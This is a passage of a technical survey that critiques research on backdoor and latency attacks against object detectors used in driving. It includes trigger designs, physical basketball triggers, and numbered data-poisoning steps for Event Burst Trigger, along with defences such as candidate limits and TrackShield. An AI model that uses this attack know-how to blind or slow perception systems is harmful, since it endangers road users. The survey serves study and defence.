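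The shortest combination is (0, 1), with α₁ = 1/6 and α₂ = 5/6. Its dot product with each gradient is 1, so both losses fall by the same amount. The backdoor learns more slowly than with equal weights, but without reducing clean accuracy. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the shortest combination has length zero, and no small step can lower both losses.

MGDA sets only the balance between the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and the λ values inside the backdoor loss stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues do not compare MGDA with fixed values of α₁ and α₂, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success depends on MGDA.

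### Results on COCO and VOC

Zhang and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5-s, a small version of YOLOv5, on COCO and PASCAL VOC with a poisoning rate of 10%. The standard trigger was a half-transparent chessboard pattern one eighth of the image's width and height, so it covered 1/64 of the area. Each triggered test image had one patch in a random position.

The table gives the mAP without the trigger, followed by the mAP with it.

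| Dataset and detector | No backdoor | Sponge | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 37.4 / 33.2 | 35.8 / 0.4 | 36.0 / 6.6 |
| COCO, YOLOv5-s | 35.3 / 32.6 | 34.5 / 2.1 | 34.1 / 8.5 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 49.8 / 46.6 | 47.9 / 0.6 | 48.2 / 11.1 |
| VOC, YOLOv5-s | 52.7 / 50.3 | 50.4 / 3.6 | 50.1 / 13.5 |

These results support the claim that one trigger affects the whole image. A patch on 1/64 of the area can touch only a few of the objects, and it lowers the mAP of a detector without a backdoor by only 2.4 to 4.2 points, so errors near the patch alone could not bring the mAP down to 0.4. In the paper's introduction, Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the loss for Faster R-CNN on VOC as about 99.9%. The fall from 47.9 to 0.6 is a loss of 98.7%.

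On clean images, the backdoored detectors score 0.8 to 2.6 points lower than detectors without a backdoor. Luo and colleagues reported a drop of 0.5 to 1.0 points, but Faster R-CNN is the only detector the two papers share. Control over training therefore gave Zhang's attacker no obvious advantage in stealth on this measure, even with an algorithm that protects the loss on clean images.

Sponge's low mAP does not show how many false boxes it produces. Average precision ranks boxes by confidence, so false boxes lower it only if they rank above correct ones. If a detector finds all four objects in an image with confidence above 0.8 and adds a thousand false boxes at 0.1, its average precision is still perfect. Sponge must therefore give false boxes high confidence, spoil the correct boxes, or both. Its box term can spoil correct boxes by shrinking them. A box with the right centre but half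 the right width and height has an IoU of 0.25 with the object and counts as false. Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of boxes per image, but the delay in their timing test is indirect evidence that it is large.

As with Luo's attack, it is uncertain whether Blinding really makes objects vanish. Zhang and colleagues infer from a mAP below 15 that the detector misses most objects. Dunnett and colleagues criticise using mAP this way instead of counting disappearances, and Zhang's own results give some reason to doubt the inference. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, the trigger reduces AP50 from 56.5 to 14.2, a quarter of its clean value, but reduces AP75 from 38.7 to 5.7, about 15%. If the trigger removed detections at random and left the other boxes unchanged, both scores would fall in roughly the same proportion. The remaining boxes may fit their objects less well, or the objects still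 detected may be ones that the detector located imprecisely even without the trigger.

Blinding also doesn't remove every detection. On triggered VOC images, the backdoored YOLOv5-s still has an AP50 of 28.4, compared with 77.2 for the same detector without a backdoor. A vehicle using the backdoored detector would sometimes still detect objects, but very unreliably.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with scene-level backdoors of this type to test a method for finding them. They trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 on COCO and VOC with varying triggers and poisoning rates, and kept only models with an AP50 above 60% on clean images and below 5% under attack. None of Zhang's four Blinding models would meet the second condition, because their AP50 with the trigger ranges from 14.2% to 28.4%. The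 work shows that more than one group can produce the attack, but it doesn't show how often an attempt succeeds, because Wang and colleagues discarded the failures.

### What the attack depends on

Zhang and colleagues varied one setting at a time for YOLOv5-s on COCO. A larger trigger made the attack stronger, but changing its opacity made little difference. Four trigger patterns (the chessboard, a cartoon cat, a basketball and random noise) gave similar results in digital images.

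The objectness term contributed most in both versions of the attack. Removing the box term raised Sponge's poisoned mAP of 2.1 by about 9%, and removing the classification term raised it by about 12%. These are presumably percentage points, since 12% of 2.1 is only a quarter of a point. If so, removing either term still leaves the detector with a mAP of 11 to 14 under the trigger, which is far below the 32.6 of a detector without a backdoor but not a nearly complete collapse.

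The poisoning rate had only a slight effect, plausibly because of how the attack is designed. A poison-only attack has one loss, and the backdoor's weight in it depends largely on the number of poisoned examples. Detector Collapse gives the backdoor its own loss, and MGDA can give that loss more weight when its gradient is small. Each triggered image also trains the network on every region it contains, whereas each of Luo's marked objects provides a single example of an object to ignore.

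For the same reason, the poisoning rate is a poor measure of how hard this attack is to carry out. An attacker who runs the training can add a trigger to as many images as they like with little effort. The difficult part is getting a customer to outsource the training to them or download the finished model.

### A comparison on unequal terms

Zhang and colleagues compared Detector Collapse with the attacks of Chan, Luo and Cheng. They tested every attack with one trigger in a random position. On COCO, the mAP with the trigger was as follows:

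| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5-s |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| Object generation (Chan) | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Regional misclassification (Chan) | 25.8 | 19.7 |
| Global misclassification (Chan) | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Luo's attack, adapted to add boxes | 11.7 | 15.2 |
| Luo's attack, disappearance | 16.6 | 22.6 |
| Clean-label attack, appearance | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| Clean-label attack, disappearance | 29.3 | 30.2 |
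| Sponge | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Blinding | 6.6 | 8.5 |

The test favours Detector Collapse because most of the other attacks act near the trigger by design. Luo's and Cheng's attackers put the trigger on the object they want to hide, and a randomly placed patch will miss most objects. Under the clean-label attack, the detector scores only about two to four points below one without a backdoor, as expected if the attack works as intended and hides only the few objects under the patch. That result is poor only for an attacker who wants to disable detection across the whole scene. It is also unclear which attack this row represents. Zhang and colleagues use the name "Clean-label" for Cheng's attack in their comparison of methods, but in the experiments they cite a different paper for it, on poisoning labels without changing images.

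Luo's attack appears twice because Zhang and colleagues adapted it for the comparison with Sponge. The original makes objects disappear, while the adapted version creates many false boxes of random classes and sizes around the trigger. The adapted version's result is therefore weak evidence about the original.

Some of the other attacks do more damage than their design can explain. Chan's object generation attack adds false boxes of a single class. COCO has 80 classes, so ruining the score for one can lower the mAP by at most 1.25 points, but Zhang and colleagues report a drop of 16.2 points from the detector without a backdoor. Luo's disappearance attack halves the mAP with a single patch, although most objects in the image carry no trigger. Either these attacks had much broader effects than intended when Zhang and colleagues trained them, or their versions differ from the originals in ways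 the paper doesn't describe. In both cases, the comparison may overstate how well the earlier attacks perform at this task.

Chan's global misclassification attack is the closest match in scope, but Sponge's poisoned mAP is 12 to 14 points lower. Chan's attacker changes only the training data, while Zhang's also controls the training, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from a better idea and how much from greater access. An attacker with access only to the data could also target the whole scene by deleting every annotation from the triggered images. Zhang and colleagues did not include this simple attack, so their results do not establish how much an attacker gains from controlling the loss function.

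### A real basketball as the trigger

A pattern that works when a program pastes it into an image may fail in front of a camera. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a YOLOv5-s trained on COCO. They placed triggers at five angles between 15° and 165° and at five distances between 1 and 5 metres from the camera, and recorded 100 consecutive frames at each position. For a printed picture of a basketball and a real one, the percentage of successful attacks was:

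| Varied condition | Trigger | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | printed basketball | 15.0 | 54.8 | 95.0 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 47.9 |
| Angle | real basketball | 58.5 | 85.0 | 91.5 | 86.3 | 60.0 | 76.3 |
| Distance | printed basketball | 53.9 | 90.1 | 39.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| Distance | real basketball | 53.7 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 40.5 | 75.0 |

At the best angle, the printed picture works slightly better than the ball, but the ball works over a wider range. At the farthest position, the picture never triggers the backdoor, while the ball still does in about two frames out of five. The other printed patterns, including the chessboard, also stop working at that distance.

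The detector tested with printed patterns was trained with the same image throughout, while the one tested with a real ball was trained with basketballs that differed slightly from one another. Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit a basketball into each poisoned picture so that it fitted the surroundings. They also published videos in which an ordinary basketball activates both Sponge and Blinding, alongside the output of a clean detector.

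Varied examples help because they limit what the network can use to recognise the trigger. If the pattern is identical in every poisoned image, the network can rely on any detail, such as a fine edge at one scale, which a camera loses when the trigger is farther away or at an angle. If the basketballs differ in size, lighting and orientation, only features common to all of them, such as the colour and the curved seams, reliably predict when the backdoor loss applies. These features are more likely to remain visible in a photograph.

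In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with fixed triggers. They trained DETR to label every object "person" when a patch appeared in the top-left corner of the image. When they moved the patch across a grid of 144 positions, the attack succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. A patch that replaced the pixels beneath it worked 87% of the time at its training size of 50 pixels, and less often when they enlarged or shrank it. Their remedy resembles Zhang's. They photographed a mug from several angles and inserted it into the training images at many sizes and positions. This was a targeted attack on a different detector, but a scene-level attacker also needs a trigger that works wherever it appears.

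Zhang's experiment does not isolate the benefit of varied training, because it also changes the test object. A ball looks much the same from every side, while a flat picture seen at 15° to its surface appears about a quarter as wide as from the front, so some of the ball's advantage across angles must come from its shape. The results across distances are better evidence for varied training, since a ball and a picture of the same size appear to shrink equally as they move away. Showing the real ball to a detector trained on the fixed picture would have been a stronger test.

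The success rates are also less precise than they look. With 100 frames per position, every rate should be a whole percentage, yet Zhang and colleagues report values such as 58.45% without explaining them. They also do not define success for an attack that affects a whole scene, or specify whether the table describes Sponge or Blinding. The 100 frames from each position are consecutive and nearly identical, so they provide much less information than 100 separate attempts would.

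A natural trigger makes accidental activation more likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker choose a rare object, but a basketball is not very rare, and COCO has a class for sports balls. If an ordinary ball in a customer's test images disabled the detector, the customer could discover the backdoor. This does not happen often enough to ruin the clean mAP, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how the detector behaves on clean images that contain balls.

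The tests do not reach driving distances, although one version of the paper has "in Autonomous Driving" in its title. The longest distance tested was 5 metres, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in 0.36 seconds. At that distance, the success rate with the real ball had fallen to 40.5%. A trigger that works only within the last few metres would leave the detector unimpaired for most of the car's approach.

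## 2019 to 2026: backdoors that slow a detector down

Sponge delays a detector's output as well as making it wrong, because NMS has to process its surplus boxes. Most other parts of the detector take about the same time on every image. The backbone, for example, does the same arithmetic for an empty road as for a crowded one because its grid has a fixed size.

### How the cost of NMS grows

NMS does the most work when no candidate removes any other. It then compares the most confident of N boxes with N − 1 others, the next with N − 2, and so on down to 1, which adds up to

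N(N − 1)/2

comparisons. In their survey of the field, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, describe Groundswell, an attack that alters the input image and needs no backdoor. It raises the number of candidates in a small YOLOv5 from 101 to about 19,000. The worst case therefore rises from 101 × 100 / 2 = 5,050 comparisons to about 180 million. There are 188 times as many candidates, but almost 36,000 times as many possible comparisons.

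The time per image rises far less, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. NMS takes only a small part of the time on an ordinary image, and a GPU can make many comparisons at once. A program that processes boxes in order also skips those it has already removed. If 1,000 candidates all lie on one pedestrian, a single pass of 999 comparisons can remove all the duplicates, whereas 1,000 boxes that don't overlap need 499,500 comparisons. Sponge brings NMS closer to this worst case by shrinking its false boxes so that they overlap less.

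In the worst case, NMS compares every pair of candidates, so doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples the work. If the work grew factorially, as Zhang and colleagues claim, NMS would be unusable even without an attack. Twenty candidates would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ comparisons instead of at most 190. At a billion comparisons a second, that would take 77 years.

### Slowing a detector without a backdoor

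The idea of overloading NMS comes from adversarial attacks. Daedalus (2019) shrinks the boxes so that NMS can't remove the false ones, but it was designed to lower accuracy. Delay became the goal with *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022), which uses a single perturbation that an attacker can add to any image. The perturbation creates phantom objects while preserving the original detections, so the attack can go unnoticed for longer.

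Both methods require a lot of computation from the attacker because they calculate gradients for the overlap of every pair of boxes. Erh-Chung Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler method in *Overload* (2023). The conference version, *Overload* (2024), reports that a single image took ten times as long as normal to process on an Nvidia NX, a small computer for use inside devices. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues changed the term for box area to reduce overlap further. According to the survey, their attack increased NMS time by up to 550%.

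Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) retested these four attacks on seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. As Gu and colleagues report, the attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and the universal perturbations failed on a new dataset. Monteuuis and colleagues also timed NMS with artificial sets of candidates. They concluded that on a GPU, no attack could exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds, because YOLOv5 can produce at most 25,000 candidates and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. When NMS runs on a CPU, an attack can delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds, but YOLOv8 by less than half a second.

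A backdoor avoids the transfer problem because the attacker plants the weakness in the customer's own model and doesn't have to guess which model the customer uses. The other limits still apply, since the model can produce only so many candidates and a fast GPU processes them quickly.

### The first latency backdoors in detectors

*Sponge Backdoor Attack*, a 2024 paper at the neural-network conference IJCNN, moved the attack from the image to the training data. The attacker poisons this data so that NMS takes longer on images with the trigger, while accuracy on clean images stays about the same. Gu and colleagues list it as a purely digital experiment and give no figure for the slowdown, so its strength is hard to compare with that of later attacks.

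Detector Collapse came out the same year, and Zhang and colleagues call it the first sponge attack to use a backdoor. That claim is wrong for neural networks in general, since Zhang and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 paper on efficiency backdoors in networks that choose their computing path for each input. The IJCNN paper makes the claim doubtful even for detectors.

An attacker can also target NMS after training. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) describes an attack that uses Rowhammer, which accesses certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells change. The survey reports that changing 31 bits added as much as 71.6 milliseconds, making the detector about 20 times slower. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data but must be able to run code on the same machine.

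### Detector Collapse on a CPU and on GPUs

Zhang and colleagues timed Sponge on three devices. These are their results for COCO, in milliseconds per image:

| Detector | Device | No backdoor | Sponge | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | CPU | 99.3 | 691.2 | 7.0× |
| YOLOv5 | RTX 3090 | 6.3 | 137.5 | 21.8× |
| YOLOv5 | RTX 4090 | 5.1 | 114.3 | 22.4× |
| Faster R-CNN | CPU | 1,937.5 | 20,410.1 | 10.5× |
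| Faster R-CNN | RTX 3090 | 94.4 | 864.2 | 9.2× |
| Faster R-CNN | RTX 4090 | 77.0 | 753.8 | 9.8× |

The results on VOC are similar. Zhang and colleagues summarise all of them as an average slowdown of about 7 to 10 times, which obscures the much larger effect on YOLOv5 with a GPU. They average the milliseconds across devices before comparing times with and without the backdoor, so the result mostly reflects the CPU, which accounts for 90% of YOLOv5's total time without a backdoor. This method gives a slowdown of 8.5 times for YOLOv5, whereas the mean of the three devices' slowdowns is 17. The paper also mistakenly reports the sum of the three devices' frame rates for the attacked YOLOv5 on COCO, 17.4 images a second, as their average, which is 5.8.

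The GPU results matter most for a system that has to keep up with a camera. Only YOLOv5 on a GPU meets the 33-millisecond deadline without an attack, and the trigger makes it miss by about 80 to 100 milliseconds. YOLOv5 on a CPU and Faster R-CNN on all three devices already miss the deadline without the trigger.

However, those GPU delays are surprisingly long. Groundswell's 19,000 candidates added 26 milliseconds to a small YOLOv5, apparently also on an RTX 3090. If the delay grows with the square of the number of candidates, YOLOv5's maximum of 25,000 should add about 45 milliseconds, but Sponge added 131. The result also conflicts with the conclusion of Monteuuis and colleagues that NMS on a GPU can't exceed 100 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of candidates, the NMS software or how long NMS took by itself, so the reason for the difference is unclear. In Faster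 R-CNN, some of the delay may come from outside NMS, because the second stage runs part of the network on every proposal it receives.

### Event Burst Trigger: false boxes that NMS removes again

Sponge's false boxes survive NMS and ruin the output, so anyone who looks at the detections will see that something is wrong. A slowdown that left the output intact would be harder to notice. *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, July 2026) presented an attack designed to cause such a slowdown with poisoned data alone.

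Their victim is SpikeYOLO, a detector for event cameras. Each pixel in such a camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes, recording its position, the time and whether it became brighter or darker. SpikeYOLO is a spiking neural network, whose neurons add up their input over time and fire when the total passes a threshold. A still scene causes little activity, so the network uses little energy, which suits small devices.

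The attacker prepares the training data as follows:

1. Choose a random share of the training frames, between 5% and 20% in the experiments.
2. Add the trigger events to each chosen frame.
3. Keep all the correct boxes and add many overlapping false ones in the background areas that the trigger affects.
4. Let the victim fine-tune a pre-trained SpikeYOLO on this data with the standard loss and software.

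The detector learns to propose thousands of boxes when an image contains the trigger. Because the boxes overlap heavily, non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes most of them, and the final output should stay close to normal.

Baek and colleagues tried three triggers. The single patch contains only brightening events or only darkening events. The weighted patch imitates the events that real objects cause. The third is sparse noise across the whole frame, which continues over consecutive frames so that its effect builds up in the neurons.

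The size of the false boxes matters because SpikeYOLO, like other YOLO detectors, detects small, medium-sized and large objects on separate grids. False boxes of 8 by 8 pixels, which match the grid for small objects, increased NMS time by 1,586%. Boxes of 2 by 2 pixels, too small for any grid, increased it by only 221%. Boxes of 40 by 40 pixels slowed NMS almost as much as the 8-pixel boxes, but reduced mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.666 to 0.294. Baek and colleagues therefore used 8-pixel boxes in their main tests.

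They tested the attack on GEN1, an urban driving dataset, using an RTX 4080 GPU. The table shows some of their results. Annotation strength controls how densely the attacker adds false boxes.

| Trigger | Frames poisoned | Annotation strength | mAP at IoU 0.5 | Candidates | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.666 | – | 0.165 | 42.6 |
| single patch | 10% | 1.0 | 0.646 | 5,695 | 2.245 | 45.1 |
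| weighted patch | 20% | 1.0 | 0.645 | 3,250 | 1.055 | 43.6 |
| noise | 10% | 0.5 | 0.645 | 5,417 | 1.935 | 44.5 |
| noise | 10% | 1.0 | 0.580 | 7,029 | 2.872 | 44.1 |
| noise | 20% | 0.5 | 0.579 | 7,565 | 3.570 | 46.4 |
| noise | 20% | 1.0 | 0.567 | 10,495 | 6.660 | 49.5 |

The headline result, NMS that is up to 38 times slower, comes from the last row. The whole detector slows down by only 22% in that row, and even that may be too high. The percentages for the noise trigger imply a clean time of 40.6 milliseconds, but the paper's table gives 42.6, which would make the slowdown 16%.

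A formula in the survey by Gu and colleagues explains the gap between the two numbers. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole process becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times slower. NMS takes 0.165 of SpikeYOLO's 42.6 milliseconds, so f is 0.0039. With A at about 40, the formula predicts a total slowdown of 1.15, close to the measured 1.16. To double the total time, the attacker would have to make NMS about 260 times slower. Baek and colleagues write that NMS can become a dominant bottleneck, but it accounts for only 13% of the total time even in their strongest setting.

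In the weaker settings, the extra time is barely larger than the differences between repeated measurements. The paper reports one of these settings (noise, 10% of frames, strength 1.0) twice, with total times of 44.1 and 45.4 milliseconds.

The results confirm that NMS time grows nearly quadratically with the number of candidates. Between the weakest and strongest noise settings in the table, the number of candidates rises by a factor of 1.9 and NMS time by a factor of 3.4. The software probably computes the overlap of every pair before it removes any boxes, as many GPU versions of NMS do. If it removed boxes as it went, heavy overlap should let NMS finish early.

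Baek and colleagues' data give little support for their conclusion that annotation strength affects the delay more directly than the poisoning rate does. Doubling the strength at a poisoning rate of 10% raised NMS time by 48%, while doubling the rate at a strength of 0.5 raised it by 84%.

### Is a loss of 0.099 preserved accuracy?

Baek and colleagues say Event Burst Trigger largely preserves accuracy, reducing mAP at an IoU of 0.5 by less than 0.099. The largest loss is exactly 0.099, from 0.666 to 0.567, in the setting with the slowest NMS. That is 15% of the original score, or 9.9 points on the 100-point scale that the other papers use. Zhang's Sponge models lost between 1.4 and 2.0 points of AP50 on clean images. By that standard, the strongest version of Event Burst Trigger doesn't preserve accuracy. Some weaker versions do, losing about 2 points, but they add only 1 to 3 milliseconds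 per frame.

The paper also does not make clear which frames the scores come from. It lists mAP as a measure of performance on benign inputs, but its explanation of the loss concerns frames with the trigger. If the scores come from clean frames, a customer could notice the problem by comparing them with SpikeYOLO's usual result. If they come from triggered frames, the customer would see nothing unusual in a normal test, but the attack would cause wrong detections as well as delay.

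### Event Burst Trigger on a small device

Baek and colleagues repeated the attack on a Jetson Orin Nano because a small device has less computing power to spare. NMS became 3.87 times slower, a much smaller slowdown than on the desktop GPU. Minimum CPU use rose from 53% to 75%, while peak use was 100% with and without the attack. Neurons also fired 14% more often on the grid for small objects and 292% more often on the grid for large ones, which reduces the energy savings of a spiking network.

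The higher CPU use could delay other programs on the device, such as a tracker or a route planner. Baek and colleagues do not report total time per frame on the Jetson or count missed deadlines, so they haven't shown such delays. They insert the trigger events digitally. An outsider would probably find it harder to create noise across a camera's whole view than to attach a patch to an object.

The only defence tested was STRIP, which blends an input with other inputs and checks whether the model's response stays suspiciously stable. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs, STRIP detected at most 2.7% of triggered ones. The version tested measures the confidence of a target class, but this attack has no target class.

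### From a slow detector to a late decision

The danger of a delay depends on how the rest of the system handles it. Suppose a car's camera takes 30 images a second and the attacked YOLOv5 needs 137.5 milliseconds to process each one. If the system queues every image, about 23 are waiting after one second, and the detector will not finish the newest for another three seconds. If the system always skips to the latest image, the planner uses information up to 0.31 seconds old. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 4.3 metres in that time, compared with about half a metre when the detector runs normally.

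Sponge's wrong boxes are more dangerous than its delay, because a detector with a mAP of 2.1 would be nearly useless even with no delay. Delay would matter more if the boxes stayed correct. Event Burst Trigger is designed to keep them correct, but it adds at most 7 milliseconds on a desktop GPU.

The delay can grow after the boxes leave the detector. Most driving systems pass them to a tracker, which gives each object an identity and follows it from frame to frame. The tracker predicts where each known object should be, matches the predictions with the new boxes, and starts a new track for any box without a match. With M tracks and N boxes, it compares M × N pairs. False boxes create false tracks, which remain for a while after their boxes disappear. If the detector outputs 300 false boxes per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, the number of tracks can approach 9,000.

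In SlowTrack (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues exploited this without a backdoor. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the attack made the tracker 454 times slower on average and the whole camera system 28 times slower. By the formula above, the tracker normally took about 6% of the total time. In simulations with Baidu's Apollo driving software, about 95% of attacked vehicles crashed, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks, but this result applies to one software system in one simulator. In a later test on a Jetson AGX Orin, the tracker slowed by a smaller factor, from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds, and the average number of tracks rose from about 20 to 1,678. Tracking accuracy also collapsed, so delay may not be the only cause of crashes under SlowTrack.

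A trigger that removes detections instead reduces the tracker's workload. The tracker may hide the failure at first by predicting where the missing objects have gone. With a memory of 30 frames at 30 frames per second, it can do this for one second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres. It can't predict the position of an object that the detector has never found. Gu and colleagues also cite evidence that an attack on a detector may need to succeed more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's output. Since Blinding leaves some detections, a tracker might compensate for part of the loss, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

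A system can recognise a late detector output more easily than one that is wrongly empty. A timer can flag that no boxes have arrived within 50 milliseconds, but an empty list that arrives on time could be correct, because the road may be empty. Once the timer runs out, the system can slow the vehicle, rely on another sensor or stop. Stopping may prevent a collision, but it lets anyone with the trigger halt the vehicle at will, and stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous.

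No attack in this section is known to have happened outside research. Some of the perception attacks in the survey were tested on target hardware, with projectors or on a closed vehicle testbed, but none were tested in a full on-road deployment. The testbed attack used messages between vehicles to slow their shared perception and did not involve a backdoor. Latency backdoors in detectors have been tested only with digital inputs and timed on ordinary computers, except in the basketball tests by Zhang and colleagues, which measured success rates, not delay.

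### Limiting the number of boxes

The most direct countermeasure is to limit the number of candidates that enter NMS. This works whether the extra boxes come from an altered image or a backdoor, and it does not require finding the backdoor first. For example, a limit of 1,000 candidates keeps NMS below half a million comparisons.

A limit on the number of boxes keeps the detector fast only if it applies before NMS. The widely used Ultralytics software for YOLO models passes at most 30,000 candidates to NMS and keeps at most 300 boxes afterwards. The limit of 30,000 has no effect on YOLOv5 or YOLOv8, because neither produces that many candidates. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the output limit from 300 to 10, which reduced the number of final boxes under the four attacks from 152–300 to 6–8. As Gu and colleagues point out, NMS has already run by then, so the change protects the tracker from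 too many new boxes but doesn't make the detector faster. A limit of 10 would also discard real objects on a busy street.

Limiting the number of candidate boxes before NMS also has a drawback, because the limit normally keeps the most confident ones. If a backdoor gives its false boxes higher confidence than the real ones, the limit will discard the real ones, and the detector will finish on time but miss real objects. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured how such a limit affects NMS time during an attack.

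The evidence is better for limits inside the tracker. TrackShield, a defence by Gu and other colleagues, limits how many tracks and boxes take part in each round of matching. Against SlowTrack, these limits alone reduced the tracker's time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. Also restricting new tracks and deleting suspicious ones reduced it to 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. TrackShield takes about one millisecond per frame, but it doesn't restore tracking accuracy or stop delays in earlier steps. In a tracker that compares the appearance of objects, that comparison still took 10.85 seconds per frame under attack.

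### Faster NMS and detectors without it

Monteuuis and colleagues show that running NMS on a GPU reduces how much an attacker can slow the detector down. It doesn't limit how much work NMS may have to do, however. Some researchers have explored a version of NMS that always takes the same time, mainly to stop attackers from learning about the model by timing it. This would also prevent slowdowns, but every ordinary image would take as long as the worst case the system allows.

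A more radical solution is to use a detector without NMS. The transformer detector RT-DETR always returns 300 predictions, and newer YOLO models such as YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to give one box per object. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked all three with altered images on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' running time changed by no more than 1%, but the many false boxes slowed the tracker that processed their output.

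A barely visible perturbation, which changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, slowed the detector and the tracker ByteTrack together by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47, and no frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline. A perturbation four times as strong slowed YOLOv10 with ByteTrack by a factor of up to 6.9, and 62% of frames missed the deadline. With another tracker, OC-SORT, the factor reached 13.5 and every frame missed the deadline. Removing NMS therefore protects the detector, but the system as a whole can still be slowed down.

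A backdoor might do more damage than the barely visible perturbation, because the attacker changes the model and doesn't have to keep pixel changes small. Gu and colleagues did not test a backdoor, but they did test a limit on the boxes that reach the tracker, which reduced the slowdown from the weaker perturbation to between 1.01 and 1.03 times. For RT-DETR, the setting that achieved 1.01 let through only 42% of the detections on clean images, so a car using it would lose more than half of its detections in normal driving to avoid a slowdown that caused no missed deadlines.

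### Training against delay

A developer can also train the detector to resist attacks on its speed. For small devices, *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) proposes exposing the detector to latency attacks during training and teaching it to ignore false objects in the background. The survey reports that this training raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second on a Jetson Orin NX.

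The method lengthens training and may reduce accuracy on clean images. Its tests used altered images, so they provide little evidence about backdoors. If the attacker runs the training, as in Detector Collapse, the customer cannot use the method. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data could use it, but the poisoned annotations in Event Burst Trigger would work against it, because they train the detector to find objects in the background. Scanning a finished model for a backdoor avoids this conflict.

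The operator of a finished detector can monitor it for slowdowns. Baek and colleagues recommend recording the number of candidates and the time spent in NMS, which accuracy tests don't measure. In their strongest setting, NMS time rises from 0.2 to 6.7 milliseconds, which is easy to see in a log. But a crowded street produces more candidates than an empty one, so the alarm threshold has to allow for busy scenes. An attacker who accepts a smaller slowdown can stay below that threshold.

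## 2024 to 2026: repeated tests with stricter measures and physical triggers

Establishing that a marked object has vanished takes more care than timing a detector's output. Luo et al. and Zhang et al. both inferred disappearance from a fall in mAP. Later researchers counted vanished objects individually and put triggers on real traffic signs. In these tests, most of the older attacks were much weaker than the original papers suggest, although they sometimes worked very well on DINO.

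### Two routes to the same average precision

Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians, and the trigger makes the detector miss two of them. The detector finds the other two and returns no false boxes. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and recall goes no higher, so the average precision is 0.5.

If the detector finds all four people but the confidence ranking places a false box immediately before each correct one, precision at the four correct boxes is 1/2, 2/4, 3/6 and 4/8. The average precision is again 0.5, although the detector missed no one. With nine false boxes before each correct one, it would be 0.1.

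Dunnett and colleagues repeated Luo's attack for *BadDet+* (January 2026) and saw errors of this kind. The detectors often drew two boxes on one marked object or put a "phantom" box beside it. On images with the trigger, the poisoned models' mAP was 4.9 for FCOS, 3.8 for Faster R-CNN and 0.2 for DINO. Judged by mAP, the attack succeeded on all three, but it hid only 28.7% of the marked objects from FCOS and 44.4% from Faster R-CNN, compared with 97.9% from DINO.

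mAP is still a sensible measure for some attacks. Wang and colleagues used a low AP50 to select their scene-level backdoors, which is reasonable for an attack like Sponge, where any error helps the attacker.

### Triggers on real traffic signs

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, questioned another assumption, that a trigger digitally pasted into training images will also work as a real object in front of a camera. They attacked several types of detector used to find traffic signs and vehicles, then tested the attacks by placing physical triggers in real scenes and filming them from moving cars and drones. The usual digital poisoning didn't produce effective attacks in these videos, although it does against image classifiers.

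Distance is a plausible reason for the difference. One object usually fills the picture a classifier receives, while a detector may have to find a sign only 40 pixels wide. A square sticker a tenth as wide as that sign covers about 4 by 4 pixels, and blur or glare can easily change all of them.

Doan and colleagues responded with their own poisoning method, MORPHING. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it divides a training image into a grid and pastes extra objects into the empty cells, using photographs of real triggers. The attacker therefore needs training scenes with enough free space and a separate collection of these photographs. On their project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, Doan and colleagues show physical triggers hiding six kinds of sign, including stop signs, give-way signs and an 80 km/h speed limit.

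Physical triggers had already worked well on people. For *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,800 images and video frames with ordinary T-shirts and hats as triggers. The attack hid people from the detector almost every time in most of their 19 videos. Faster R-CNN resisted poisoned data better than the YOLO models, but Ma and colleagues overcame that resistance by controlling the training, without poisoning more of the data. These results don't contradict Doan's finding, because the attack targets a single class and uses a trigger much larger than a sticker on a sign.

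### Counting objects on COCO

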